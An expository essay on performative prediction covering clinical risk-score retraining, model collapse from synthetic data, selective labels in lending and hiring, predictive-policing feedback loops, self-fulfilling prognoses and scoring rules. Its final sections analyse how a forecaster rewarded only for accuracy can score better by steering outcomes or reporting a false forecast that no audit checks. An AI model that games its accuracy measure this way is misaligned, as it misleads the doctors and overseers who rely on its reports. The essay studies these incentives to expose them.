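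The score first falls by 0.0267 and then rises by 0.0213. The second change is −0.8 times the first, and multiplying by 1.5 to undo the penalty gives b = −1.2. The untreated risk is then 0.26 + 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is the value at a score of zero on the straight line through the two observed risks. If the hospital also knows that doctors set treatment at three times the score, it can calculate that full treatment lowers the risk by 1.2/3 = 0.4. It has then recovered both the 50% risk without treatment and the 10% risk with full treatment, although every patient received between 52% and 60% of the full treatment.

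The calculation assumes a linear response, but at k = 3 the response is linear only for scores up to a third. If the hospital starts from its actual score of 0.5, the same method gives an untreated risk of 0.47 and b = −0.74, which puts the risk under full treatment at about 22% when the true figure is 10%. Hardt extends his result to some curved responses, including the logistic curve common in risk models, but the analyst has to choose a loss that matches the curve. To stay in the linear range, the hospital has to give patients deliberately low scores. In the two rounds above, 26% and then 29% of them have the complication, compared with 10% under the original score.

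The feedback and the untreated risk also have to stay the same between rounds. If better nursing lowers the untreated risk from 50% to 48% after the first round, the method gives 35%. Hardt notes that successive changes no longer identify b when conditions drift. His formulas also assume unlimited data. With 1,000 such patients in each round, the estimate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points from chance alone, because the two scores are so close together. Using scores further apart would make the estimate more precise, but it would also mean greater differences in treatment.

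His third requirement, common support, is that every kind of case must keep appearing in the records whichever model is in use. The mix of patients can change by any amount as long as no group disappears. A bank that stops lending to everyone with a certain history violates this requirement, because it never finds out whether those people would have repaid.

Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of cases by the stable signal, but not the absolute numbers. His example is a website where an item's position on the page accounts for 90% of a click and its quality for 10%. If the site keeps retraining, it eventually ranks items by quality. A ranking is enough for the website, and would be enough for a transplant waiting list.

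In medicine, though, treatments help some patients more than others, which can make the ranking fail. Suppose a second patient has an untreated risk of 40% and treatment cannot reduce it, so his b is zero. With the same penalty, his score settles at 0.27, above the 0.19 of the patient whose untreated risk is 50%, so the hospital would give more treatment to the patient it cannot help. Applying the two-step method separately to each type of patient would avoid this, but it would need enough data on each type.

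*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) shows that a hospital that already knows how its model affects outcomes can use the original training data to make an unbiased estimate of the model's performative risk. Without that knowledge, a model's influence makes learning harder. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) proves guarantees that weaken as the model changes the data of a larger share of the people sampled. In the worst case, the model's predictions make themselves true in the sample and false in the wider population, so checking the model on the sample overstates its accuracy.

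### Models trained on their own output

Language models face a similar loop when developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. Researchers call it "model collapse" when performance worsens with each cycle until the model is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites evidence that machine-written material has reached the web, benchmark datasets and the annotations that developers buy from human crowdworkers. Developers use benchmarks and annotations to check models, so machine-written material in them can affect the evidence of a model's accuracy as well as the accuracy itself.

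According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if developers train only on synthetic data, but a high enough proportion of real data keeps training stable. In Hardt's analysis, if each round's training data are 10% real text and 90% text from the latest model, the model's error shrinks by a tenth per round and halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all earlier training data and add new text in the same proportions, halving the error takes on the order of a thousand rounds, because the new real text is a shrinking share of the pool.

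*Context Collapse* (2026), however, describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. It also reports criticism that many catastrophic scenarios assume unrealistic training. The proof need not conflict with Hardt's theorem, because Hardt assumes that each model learns its training distribution perfectly, which rules out the errors that build up when every model learns from a finite sample.

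Synthetic data can also be useful if correct information enters from outside the loop. The method in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) generates new questions that target a model's weaknesses, but a strong, verified labeller supplies the answers. Each round restarts from the same base model, so errors in one model's parameters do not pass to the next. Even imperfect labels can help. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) studies real inputs labelled by a biased model and derives an exact condition under which training on this data first is better than using real data alone.

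ACP Internist reports that an editorial accompanying Vaid and colleagues' journal article compared the decline of clinical models with the collapse of language models. The comparison holds only in part. A hospital's outcomes are always real, since the patient did survive or die, but they are misleading because the score influenced the care that led to them. Collecting more of them therefore doesn't help. The hospital's equivalent of fresh human text is outcomes that the score did not influence, such as those from a holdout set or from before the score came into use.

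*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes research on intensive care data in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. This may be one reason to keep old records. In the same research, repeated updates could increase false alarms while the AUC looked stable.

### What hospitals have found

Retraining works well when the model has not influenced decisions. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency patients who came to a hospital in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017, and tested it on 455,496 later visits up to 2023. Staff never saw its predictions, so the results show what retraining can do about drift alone. Without retraining, its forecast of the beds needed each day was wrong by 7.4 beds on average.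 Retraining every six months reduced this to 4.0 beds and raised the AUC from 0.875 to 0.893.

Records from models in use are harder to interpret. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarises how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline. These death rates could mean that surgery got safer for everyone, in which case retraining would correct the score. They could also mean that surgeons took extra care with the patients it flagged, in which case retraining would make those patients look safer than they are.

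SPARRA, a score used across Scotland, predicts each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, and general practitioners can look up their patients' scores. Version 3 ran without an update from 2013 to 2023. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) fitted version 4 to records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see version 3's scores. Version 4 had an AUC of 0.799, against 0.781 for version 3. Of the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, about 4,000 more in version 4's group went on to have an emergency admission. The researchers also found that a model fitted to data from 2014 showed no significant loss of performance by 2017, so a score with some influence on care does not necessarily lose accuracy quickly.

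But all the outcomes in that comparison come from a period when doctors could use version 3 to guide care. Suppose version 3 flagged a patient and her doctor kept her out of hospital. A low score from version 4 could then count as accurate, even though it might lead the doctor to stop the care that kept her well. The comparison shows that version 4 predicts outcomes in Scotland better while version 3 is in use, but not how version 4 performs once doctors act on it instead.

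Clear failures in live use have had causes other than feedback. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) reports that at least one large academic hospital switched off a sepsis model because COVID-19 had changed the hospital's patient population, and that alerts per patient rose substantially in a sample of 24 hospitals. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* found a small but statistically significant fall in the AUC of a model that predicts deaths after surgery. The new patients differed from those in the training data, and clinicians used the pilot tool in only some cases, so feedback is not the obvious explanation.

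None of these deployments shows how much damage came from the kind of feedback that Vaid and colleagues simulated. To measure it, a hospital would have to record which predictions changed a patient's care, as those researchers recommend. Many hospitals have not retrained their models at all. According to the systematic review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, models in use often have no plan for updating.

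## What is lost when the system decides which outcomes are seen?

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, whereas a hospital that treats a high-risk patient still learns whether he had a complication, even though the treatment affected the outcome. Statisticians speak of selective labels when an institution observes outcomes only for the cases its decision lets through. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives hiring as another example, since an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires. Liu and colleagues describe the same gap in bail decisions, where detention hides whether the defendant would have returned to court and whether he would have committed another crime, the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict.

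Fybish and Susnjak distinguish missing outcomes from outcomes that the decision itself changed. When a higher interest rate pushes a borrower into default, the default is easy to misread. If the lender refuses the loan, there is no outcome to observe. Careless record-keeping can make a missing outcome misleading too. A detained defendant cannot commit crimes in the city, so an analyst who enters "did not reoffend" makes him look safe.

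### A bank that cannot find its mistake

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 80%. It has lent to only 20 people from a certain small town, and 15 of them repaid, so its score gives people from the town a 75% chance. In fact 90% of them would repay, and the bank was unlucky with the first 20. If the score is binding, the bank refuses the next 1,000 applicants from the town. It gains no new repayment records from them, and retraining on the same 20 loans gives 75% every time.

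New data correct a score that is too high but not one that is too low. Suppose that only 75% of people in another town would repay, but 18 of the first 20 did. The bank lends to the next 1,000, about 250 of them default, and the retrained score falls to about 75%. An audit would also miss a score that is too low, because the bank can compare predictions with outcomes only for people who received loans. Ordinary bad luck is enough to cause this error. Among 50 small towns with a true repayment rate of 90% and 20 loans each, chance alone would put about two below the cut-off.

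If the score is only advice, the bank can recover. Suppose its loan officers ignore one refusal in 20. Then 50 of the 1,000 applicants from the first town get loans, about 45 repay, and the town's record becomes 60 out of 70, or 86%. After retraining, the town's score is above the cut-off, so its applicants can borrow again. This works as long as the officers sometimes disagree with the score, even if they aren't trying to test it.

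Human decision-makers can also disagree with each other, and a binding rule removes this variation. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that someone turned down by one decision-maker might have been accepted by another. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) found such differences at a large American company that assigned job applicants to résumé screeners at random. A screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th.

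Discretionary exceptions can also mislead. If the loan officers make exceptions only for people they know to be reliable, those 50 borrowers may repay at 90% when the rest of the town would repay at 70%, and the score will rise when it shouldn't. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises this problem for courts, where judges see information the algorithm lacks. Randomly assigning applicants to screeners helps because chance, rather than an applicant's unrecorded qualities, determines whether he gets a lenient or a strict one.

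### Reject inference

Lenders use the term "reject inference" for estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. The crudest method counts every refusal as a failure. In the example, this would give the first town a repayment rate of 15 out of 1,020, or about 1.5%. Li and colleagues report that a similar method is common in hiring software, and they avoid it because it confuses a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision.

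A better method is to assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same recorded facts. Like the dialysis estimates, this works only if nothing important is unrecorded and the bank accepted some applicants of every kind. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when nothing is unrecorded. One reason is that these corrections typically give extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, and under a binding cut-off the bank has no recent borrowers from the town to give weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling part of the gap with cases on which experts consistently agree. That is reasonable where the experts are good, but experts who all share a prejudice would also agree consistently.

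Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases, without any correction, can lead to a model as far from the right one as its range of settings allows, even if predictions change nobody's behaviour. In their proof, every applicant has a good outcome, but the model accepts only one group, a tenth of the population. The model has a single setting, which raises one group's score as it lowers the other's. Because everyone in the accepted group does well, retraining raises that group's score to the maximum and lowers the other group's to the minimum, so the model keeps refusing the other nine tenths.

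Their remedy is to set a lower and an upper limit on each refused applicant's chance of repaying, and to train the model for the worst case between those limits. The possible error from each round of retraining is then proportional to the share of applicants refused multiplied by the width of the range. If a bank refuses 30% of applicants and knows nothing about them, the range runs from 0 to 100% and the product is 0.30. If the bank narrows the range to 20 percentage points, the product is 0.06. In a simulated lending market, the method came close to the results of training on everyone's outcomes. The bank still needs some basis for the limits. Valdrighi and colleagues show how to tighten them with data on people the bank accepted earlier, but this would help little in a town with 20 old loans.

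### Patrols that find crime where they look

Police departments have a similar problem, because they know only about the crimes that residents report or officers discover. In the 2010s many American departments bought software that forecast where crime would occur. A leading product, PredPol, borrowed its method from earthquake science. In its model, each recorded crime raised the risk of another nearby, and the added risk faded with time.

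Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested its published algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland, California. Their article, *To predict and serve?* (2016), compares police records with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Drug use was about equally common across racial groups, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum explains that such an algorithm learns how police record crime rather than where crime happens.

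To study feedback, Lum and Isaac modeled hypothetical patrols in Oakland, assuming that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm's forecasts for those places then rose further and further above its forecasts for the rest of the city. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported that Oakland's police turned predictive policing down.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. In their model, a department has one officer and two districts, A and B.

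1. Put red balls in the urn for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes already on record.
2. Each day, draw a ball, send the officer to that district, and put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate. The share of red balls then settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. The department could end up sending its officer to A nine days in ten, and its records would seem to justify this because nine tenths of the crimes it found would be there.

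If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of the patrols approaches 100%, just as savings at 11% interest eventually dwarf savings at 10%. With rates this close, the shift is very slow. If the two areas start with equal numbers of recorded crimes, B's total grows roughly as the 1.1th power of A's, so B would not get nine patrols in ten until the police had found billions of crimes. Until then, luck and the old records matter more than the difference in crime. The shift is faster when the rates differ more or when old records are discarded.

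Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's data on two Oakland districts, removing each ball with a 1% chance per round. Based on estimated drug use, the busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the officer eventually went only there. Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they enter the records regardless of where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both match the true rates, the paper's formula gives the busier district about 60% of patrols, close to the correct share. In their simulations of PredPol, however, the system remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

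Their correction changes only the third step. When the officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the department ignores 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. With a 10% crime rate in both districts, the daily chance of adding a red ball is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 and the chance of adding a black ball is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, so both are 0.9%. The urn therefore moves towards an even split. Filtering PredPol's input in this way, without altering the software, made its forecasts fluctuate around the correct shares. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail otherwise.

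### What later studies of policing found

Results from real patrols were more mixed. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers were randomly assigned a map of 20 target boxes drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The proportions of black and Latino people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The Markup (2021) notes that PredPol's founders did this research, and that it showed only that the software was no worse than analysts in this respect. Brantingham and colleagues also say that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

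Inside the target boxes, police made about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days, although arrests per crime were the same or lower. The extra arrests did not affect later forecasts, because the software used only burglaries and car thefts, which mostly come to light when victims report them. A system trained on arrests would have learned from them. But victims' reports have their own bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims report less crime received fewer predicted hot spots than their true crime rates warranted.

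Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied an American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to PredPol's forecasts, but the software kept computing the target boxes from the old forecasts without showing them to officers. This let Jabri compare boxes that police saw with similar boxes that they did not. Showing a box to police reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that it increased recorded traffic incidents. Showing boxes to police also widened racial disparities in arrests for serious violent crime and in traffic incidents.

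The direction of the feedback depends on the kind of crime. If patrols deter burglars, the area looks safer in later records, which is a problem of changed outcomes. The area looks worse when patrols record traffic offences that would otherwise go unnoticed, which is a problem of selective labels.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback both with PredPol and with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends police to places with many recent crimes. PredPol was more accurate and racially fairer on average than hot-spot policing in most scenarios, but its bias usually grew faster. PredPol's patrols mostly shifted towards white neighbourhoods when the simulation used all crime records, and towards black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults. The bias also came and went instead of growing steadily as in the urn model. The simulation left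 out deterrence, which Jabri found to be real. The Markup examined arrest records from 11 jurisdictions and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had flagged them at the time. The feedback loop is therefore well established in models, but these studies do not show how strong it was in any city that used the software.

### Authority that explores

Ensign and colleagues' correction works only if the officer sometimes visits both districts. In Jabri's jurisdiction, PredPol marked the 24 highest-risk boxes in each district on every shift, and no reweighting can recover crimes that nobody saw in the other boxes. But a system with authority can also send some patrols, loans or interviews to cases about which it has little data. Computer scientists call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means choosing whatever looks best on present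 evidence.

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on 88,666 applications to the company with the lenient and strict screeners. Its recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone. A standard algorithm ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm instead used

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty bonus

The bonus is larger for applicants whose backgrounds are rare in the training data, and it shrinks as the algorithm gathers outcomes for people like them. Both algorithms were trained on data from 2016 and 2017, then regularly retrained as they chose among applicants from 2018 and early 2019.

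| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Selective labels affected this study as well. Li and colleagues worked from old records, so they had to estimate how applicants whom the algorithms chose but recruiters had not interviewed would have fared, using similar applicants who were interviewed. Because screeners were assigned at random, the researchers could check whether recruiters were spotting good applicants by signs missing from the data. Strict screeners' picks did no better than lenient screeners', which suggests that recruiters were not doing this. But the algorithms could learn only from people whom recruiters had interviewed, and "hired" reflects the company's judgement, not performance in the job.

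The results show that giving an algorithm authority need not end the supply of data. The standard algorithm would have halved the interviews given to groups the company knew little about, while the exploring algorithm would have more than doubled them. An algorithm that controls the decision can collect data where they are most needed, whereas recruiters' disagreements produce data only by accident. In an extension, Li and colleagues found that exploration also made it easier to learn about simulated changes in applicants' potential.

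The exploring algorithm would have yielded an estimated five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard one. Li and colleagues note that exploring may not be worthwhile if the existing data are rich and conditions are stable, but an institution that never explores may not notice when conditions change.

A more serious objection is that exploration means experimenting on people who have not agreed to it. In hiring the harm is fairly small, since some people get an interview they would otherwise have missed, though someone with a better predicted chance loses a place. A loan can do more damage. If the bank makes 50 trial loans in the small town and its score of 75% is right, 12 or 13 borrowers will default and may struggle to borrow again. But if the true repayment rate is 90%, refusing everyone turns away about 900 reliable borrowers out of every 1,000 applicants, and nobody finds out.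 Small trial loans to people who know the terms seem justified despite the risk, because they can help avoid that.

The same argument is much weaker for bail, where exploration would mean releasing defendants the system rates as dangerous, and their potential victims would have no say. A court that rules out such releases has to learn from the ordinary disagreements among its judges, and making the score binding would remove those too.

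## Can a system stay accurate by making its predictions come true?

Outcomes an institution does observe can also mislead it. When a hospital withholds treatment because of a score, the result can make the score look more accurate than it did before.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, return to the example of palliative radiotherapy, which works best against the fast-growing tumours that kill soonest. In their hypothetical case, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients until experts advise treating fewer because of side effects. It then treats only those with the best predicted chance of surviving six months, so the patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy.

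Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, and that survival changes as follows.

| | Radiotherapy for everyone | Radiotherapy for slow tumours only |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 55% | 45% |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by comparing every survivor with every patient who died, which gives 9,900 pairs in both periods. The survivor has the slower tumour in 4,200 pairs under the old policy and 5,600 under the new one, and the faster tumour in 1,200 and 600. The remaining pairs are ties, which count half. The AUC rises because twenty more patients die under the new policy, all of whom had fast tumours.

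Suppose also that radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours. The centre could then have withdrawn it from those patients instead. Survival would have stayed at 55% and the AUC at 0.65, and half the patients would have avoided the side effects. A centre that compared the two policies by AUC would choose the one with 20 more deaths.

### What the theorem proves

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model, together with its treatment threshold, self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before, and harmful if some group of patients fares worse than under the old policy. Their main theorem is that some models are both. It assumes that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, that the new rule treats only some patients, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The treatment, the outcome and the model's single feature are all binary.

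Under these assumptions, the new rule changes the treatment of only one group, so any change in the AUC must come from that group. If the treatment helps both groups, there are four possible results.

| Rule based on the model | Hospital used to treat everyone | Hospital used to treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with good forecasts | AUC rises, patients fare worse | AUC rises, patients fare better |
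| Treat patients with bad forecasts | AUC falls, patients fare worse | AUC falls, patients fare better |

The AUC depends on which patients get the treatment. The gap between the groups' outcomes widens if the rule favours patients with good forecasts and narrows if it favours those with bad ones. Whether patients benefit depends instead on whether the rule adds treatment or takes it away. For a treatment that works, the change in AUC therefore doesn't show whether the model helped patients.

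The AUC is more useful if nobody knows whether the treatment works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues provide a fuller table for that case, which readers can use to work out whether patients were better off from the change in AUC and the hospital's earlier policy. They recommend the table only for looking back at models that hospitals deployed without a proper evaluation.

A good validation record does not protect against harm, because these results hold whatever the model's AUC was on the old data. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when treatment effects were not unusually large, and sometimes the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They also appeared when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other. But the proofs do not yet cover models with continuous inputs, or hospitals where only some patients already got the treatment, as in most hospitals.

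### When a falling AUC means success

In the opposite case, nobody takes a preventive drug until a model identifies who is at risk. Suppose that, without the drug, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. The model's AUC is 0.66. Doctors then prescribe the drug to the high-risk group, where heart attacks fall from 30 to 15, and the AUC drops to 0.56. If the drug cut heart attacks in that group to 10, the AUC would be 0.50, no better than chance. If the hospital withdrew the model because of its low AUC, heart attacks in the high-risk group would return to 30.

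Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that disappointing results, such as those from the outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, may have another explanation. A low AUC may mean that a model transfers badly to new hospitals, or that staff acted on its warnings and prevented the outcome. Supporting the second explanation requires evidence that staff did act on the warnings. According to the same paper, American and European drug regulators both recommend monitoring AI systems after deployment, but their guidance focuses on predictive performance.

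A calibration check works better than the AUC in these examples. It would show that the cancer model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast tumours when only 20% survived, an error the AUC missed. It would also show that the heart model forecast 30 heart attacks when 15 occurred. If nothing else has changed, the direction of the error shows whether patients gained or lost. In practice, other things do change, such as staffing or other treatments, so van Amsterdam and colleagues warn against relying on before-and-after comparisons.

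They also prove that if a model is calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated once the hospital acts on it, then for every group either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the theorem concerns only the predicted outcome. A model that led the centre to stop irradiating slow tumours would stay calibrated for survival while sparing 100 patients the side effects.

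Retraining removes even this warning. If the centre refits its harmful model to the new records, the model will correctly forecast 70% and 20%. It will be calibrated and performatively stable, with an AUC of 0.75. The only evidence against it will be the old record, in which 40% of patients with fast tumours survived.

A calibrated forecast also doesn't show what a treatment does. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which a decision-maker receives a perfectly calibrated prediction but is wrong about how much treatment past patients received, so she infers from it that a beneficial treatment is harmful. Once she learns how those patients were treated, the same prediction leads her to the right choice. A doctor at the cancer centre could make a similar mistake by reading "40% survival" as the outlook without radiotherapy when it was the outlook with it.

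### No error signal

The philosophers King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling predictions are dangerous because they hide mistakes. They imagine a city whose crime-forecasting software develops a bug that makes the hotspots it predicts essentially random. Three police captains, unaware of the bug, use the forecasts for a month.

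- Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the hotspots. They record more crime there, so the forecasts look good.
- Captain Rotation shares the hotspot shifts more evenly among her officers but keeps the number on patrol the same. The forecasts fail, and she has a reason to ask what went wrong.
- Captain Avoidance keeps officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress. Little crime gets recorded there, so she too sees the forecasts fail.

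All three captains have the same useless forecasts, but the one who acts on them most directly has the least reason to doubt them. She may trust the software more and send more officers, which would make the next month's forecasts look better still. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop. Unlike the runaway patrols in Ensign and colleagues' urn model, it requires no retraining. The forecasts can stay random while the department's confidence in them grows. A system's record of accuracy while it has authority can therefore result from that authority, and is not evidence that the system deserves it.

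Captain Deployment mistakenly treats recorded crime as independent of her patrols. But a self-fulfilling prediction can go unnoticed even when people understand how their actions affect the outcome. In another of King and Mertens's examples, doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support, knowing that he will die. His death matches the prognosis, but he would have died even if the test behind the prognosis had been wrong. Doctors who become more confident in the test after each such death are making a mistake, because these deaths give them no feedback on its accuracy.

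The city could find its bug by changing its patrols for a month. Checking the coma test the same way would mean keeping some patients on life support when doctors would normally let them die. King and Mertens accept that controlled studies can expose self-fulfilling predictions, but point out that institutions often need to act before anyone can run one. If a system is too complicated for anyone to explain, the only check available may be to compare its predictions with outcomes, which wouldn't reveal that they were self-fulfilling.

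King and Mertens treat self-defeating predictions as less of a problem than self-fulfilling ones because they produce an error signal. The heart drug example shows that this signal can mislead. An accuracy check would pass Captain Deployment's random hotspots and flag a model that had prevented 15 heart attacks.

### Does rewarding accuracy reward steering?

At the cancer centre, nobody set out to make the forecasts come true. The incentive to do so exists whenever accuracy is the goal and predictions affect outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show this by splitting performative risk, the error that a model makes on the data it gives rise to, into two parts:

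PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Here φ is the model in use now, θ is a possible replacement, and D is the data that results from using each. The first term is the replacement's error on today's data, which an analyst reduces by learning. The bracketed term is the change in that error once people start acting on the replacement. Steering reduces this change by making the world easier to predict.

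For an event that either happens or doesn't, Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, identify what makes the world easier to predict. If the forecast is r and the event's actual probability is q, then

mean squared error = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's mistake. The second is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecast is exactly right, and it is smallest when q is close to 0 or 1. Only a forecaster with influence over the event can reduce the second term, by pushing q towards 0 or 1.

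Tsoy and colleagues apply this to a company that forecasts how well its own drug works. The feedback is positive because patients who expect a drug to work do somewhat better. Suppose the drug cures 60% of patients when forecasts have no influence, and the cure rate is otherwise a weighted average of the forecast and 60%, with weight b on the forecast. Their formulas give these results.

| Feedback strength (b) | Forecast with the lowest error | Resulting cure rate | Mean squared error |
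|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 61% | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

A forecast of 60% would be exactly right in every row, with an error of 0.240. But at b = 0.5, the company minimises its error by announcing that the drug cures everyone. This announcement helps more patients recover, but exaggerated forecasts make it harder for doctors to find the most effective drug.

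When feedback is negative, as with traffic forecasts, minimising performative risk can distort the outcome less than ignoring the feedback does. Suppose that, without a forecast, a road would have a 60% chance of being the clearer of two routes, and b is −0.4. In Tsoy and colleagues' model, publishing 60% attracts enough drivers to lower the chance to 52%. Publishing 53%, the forecast with the lowest error, lowers it only to 55%.

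The incentive to make events predictable is also the same whether the events are good or bad. In Perdomo's example, an event happens one percentage point more or less often than forecast. A forecaster who always says 100% scores exactly as well as one who always says 0%, but the event happens 99% of the time with the first forecast and 1% of the time with the second. If the event is a patient's death, a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to prefer 1 death in 100 to 99.

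### Paying forecasters to be honest

Economists and statisticians usually encourage honest forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting what she believes. One such rule uses mean squared error and pays more for lower errors. The guarantee that honesty maximizes her expected pay assumes that her forecast does not affect the outcome.

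Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens without that assumption. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once she has published it. In one example, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run like the one in Merton's parable. Three forecasts would be correct under their formula for how readers respond. The last row of the table applies the formula to an incorrect forecast.

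| Forecast of a run | Actual probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

A newspaper that wanted the best accuracy score would announce that a run on the bank was certain. That forecast would be slightly too high, and it would almost certainly destroy the bank. If the newspaper had honestly forecast a 10% chance of a run, the bank would have had a 90% chance of avoiding one.

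Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast does not earn the best score, even when forecasts only weakly influence the outcome. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. If the outcome's probability responds linearly to the forecast with slope b, a forecaster who minimises squared error may be wrong by up to b/2, or ten percentage points at b = 0.2.

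If there are only two possible outcomes, a special scoring rule can make this error as small as the designer likes. But the rule is impractical because it has to reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, and it still favours some honest forecasts over others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a more hopeful result for two outcomes, showing that a simple class of rules discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits.

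Forecasting the outcome of each option separately avoids confusion about what a risk score means, but it does not remove the incentive. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that such forecasts can always be correct if predictions affect the outcome only through the choice of option. But it also adapts an example in which a forecaster can score better by lying. In medical terms, suppose that treatment A gives a patient a 50% chance of survival and treatment B gives him 25%. If the forecaster reports those chances, the doctor chooses A and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the doctor chooses B and the expected squared error falls to 0.19.

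Her forecast for B is perfectly accurate, and nobody tests her false forecast for A. An auditor who looked only at the treatments doctors chose would find nothing wrong.

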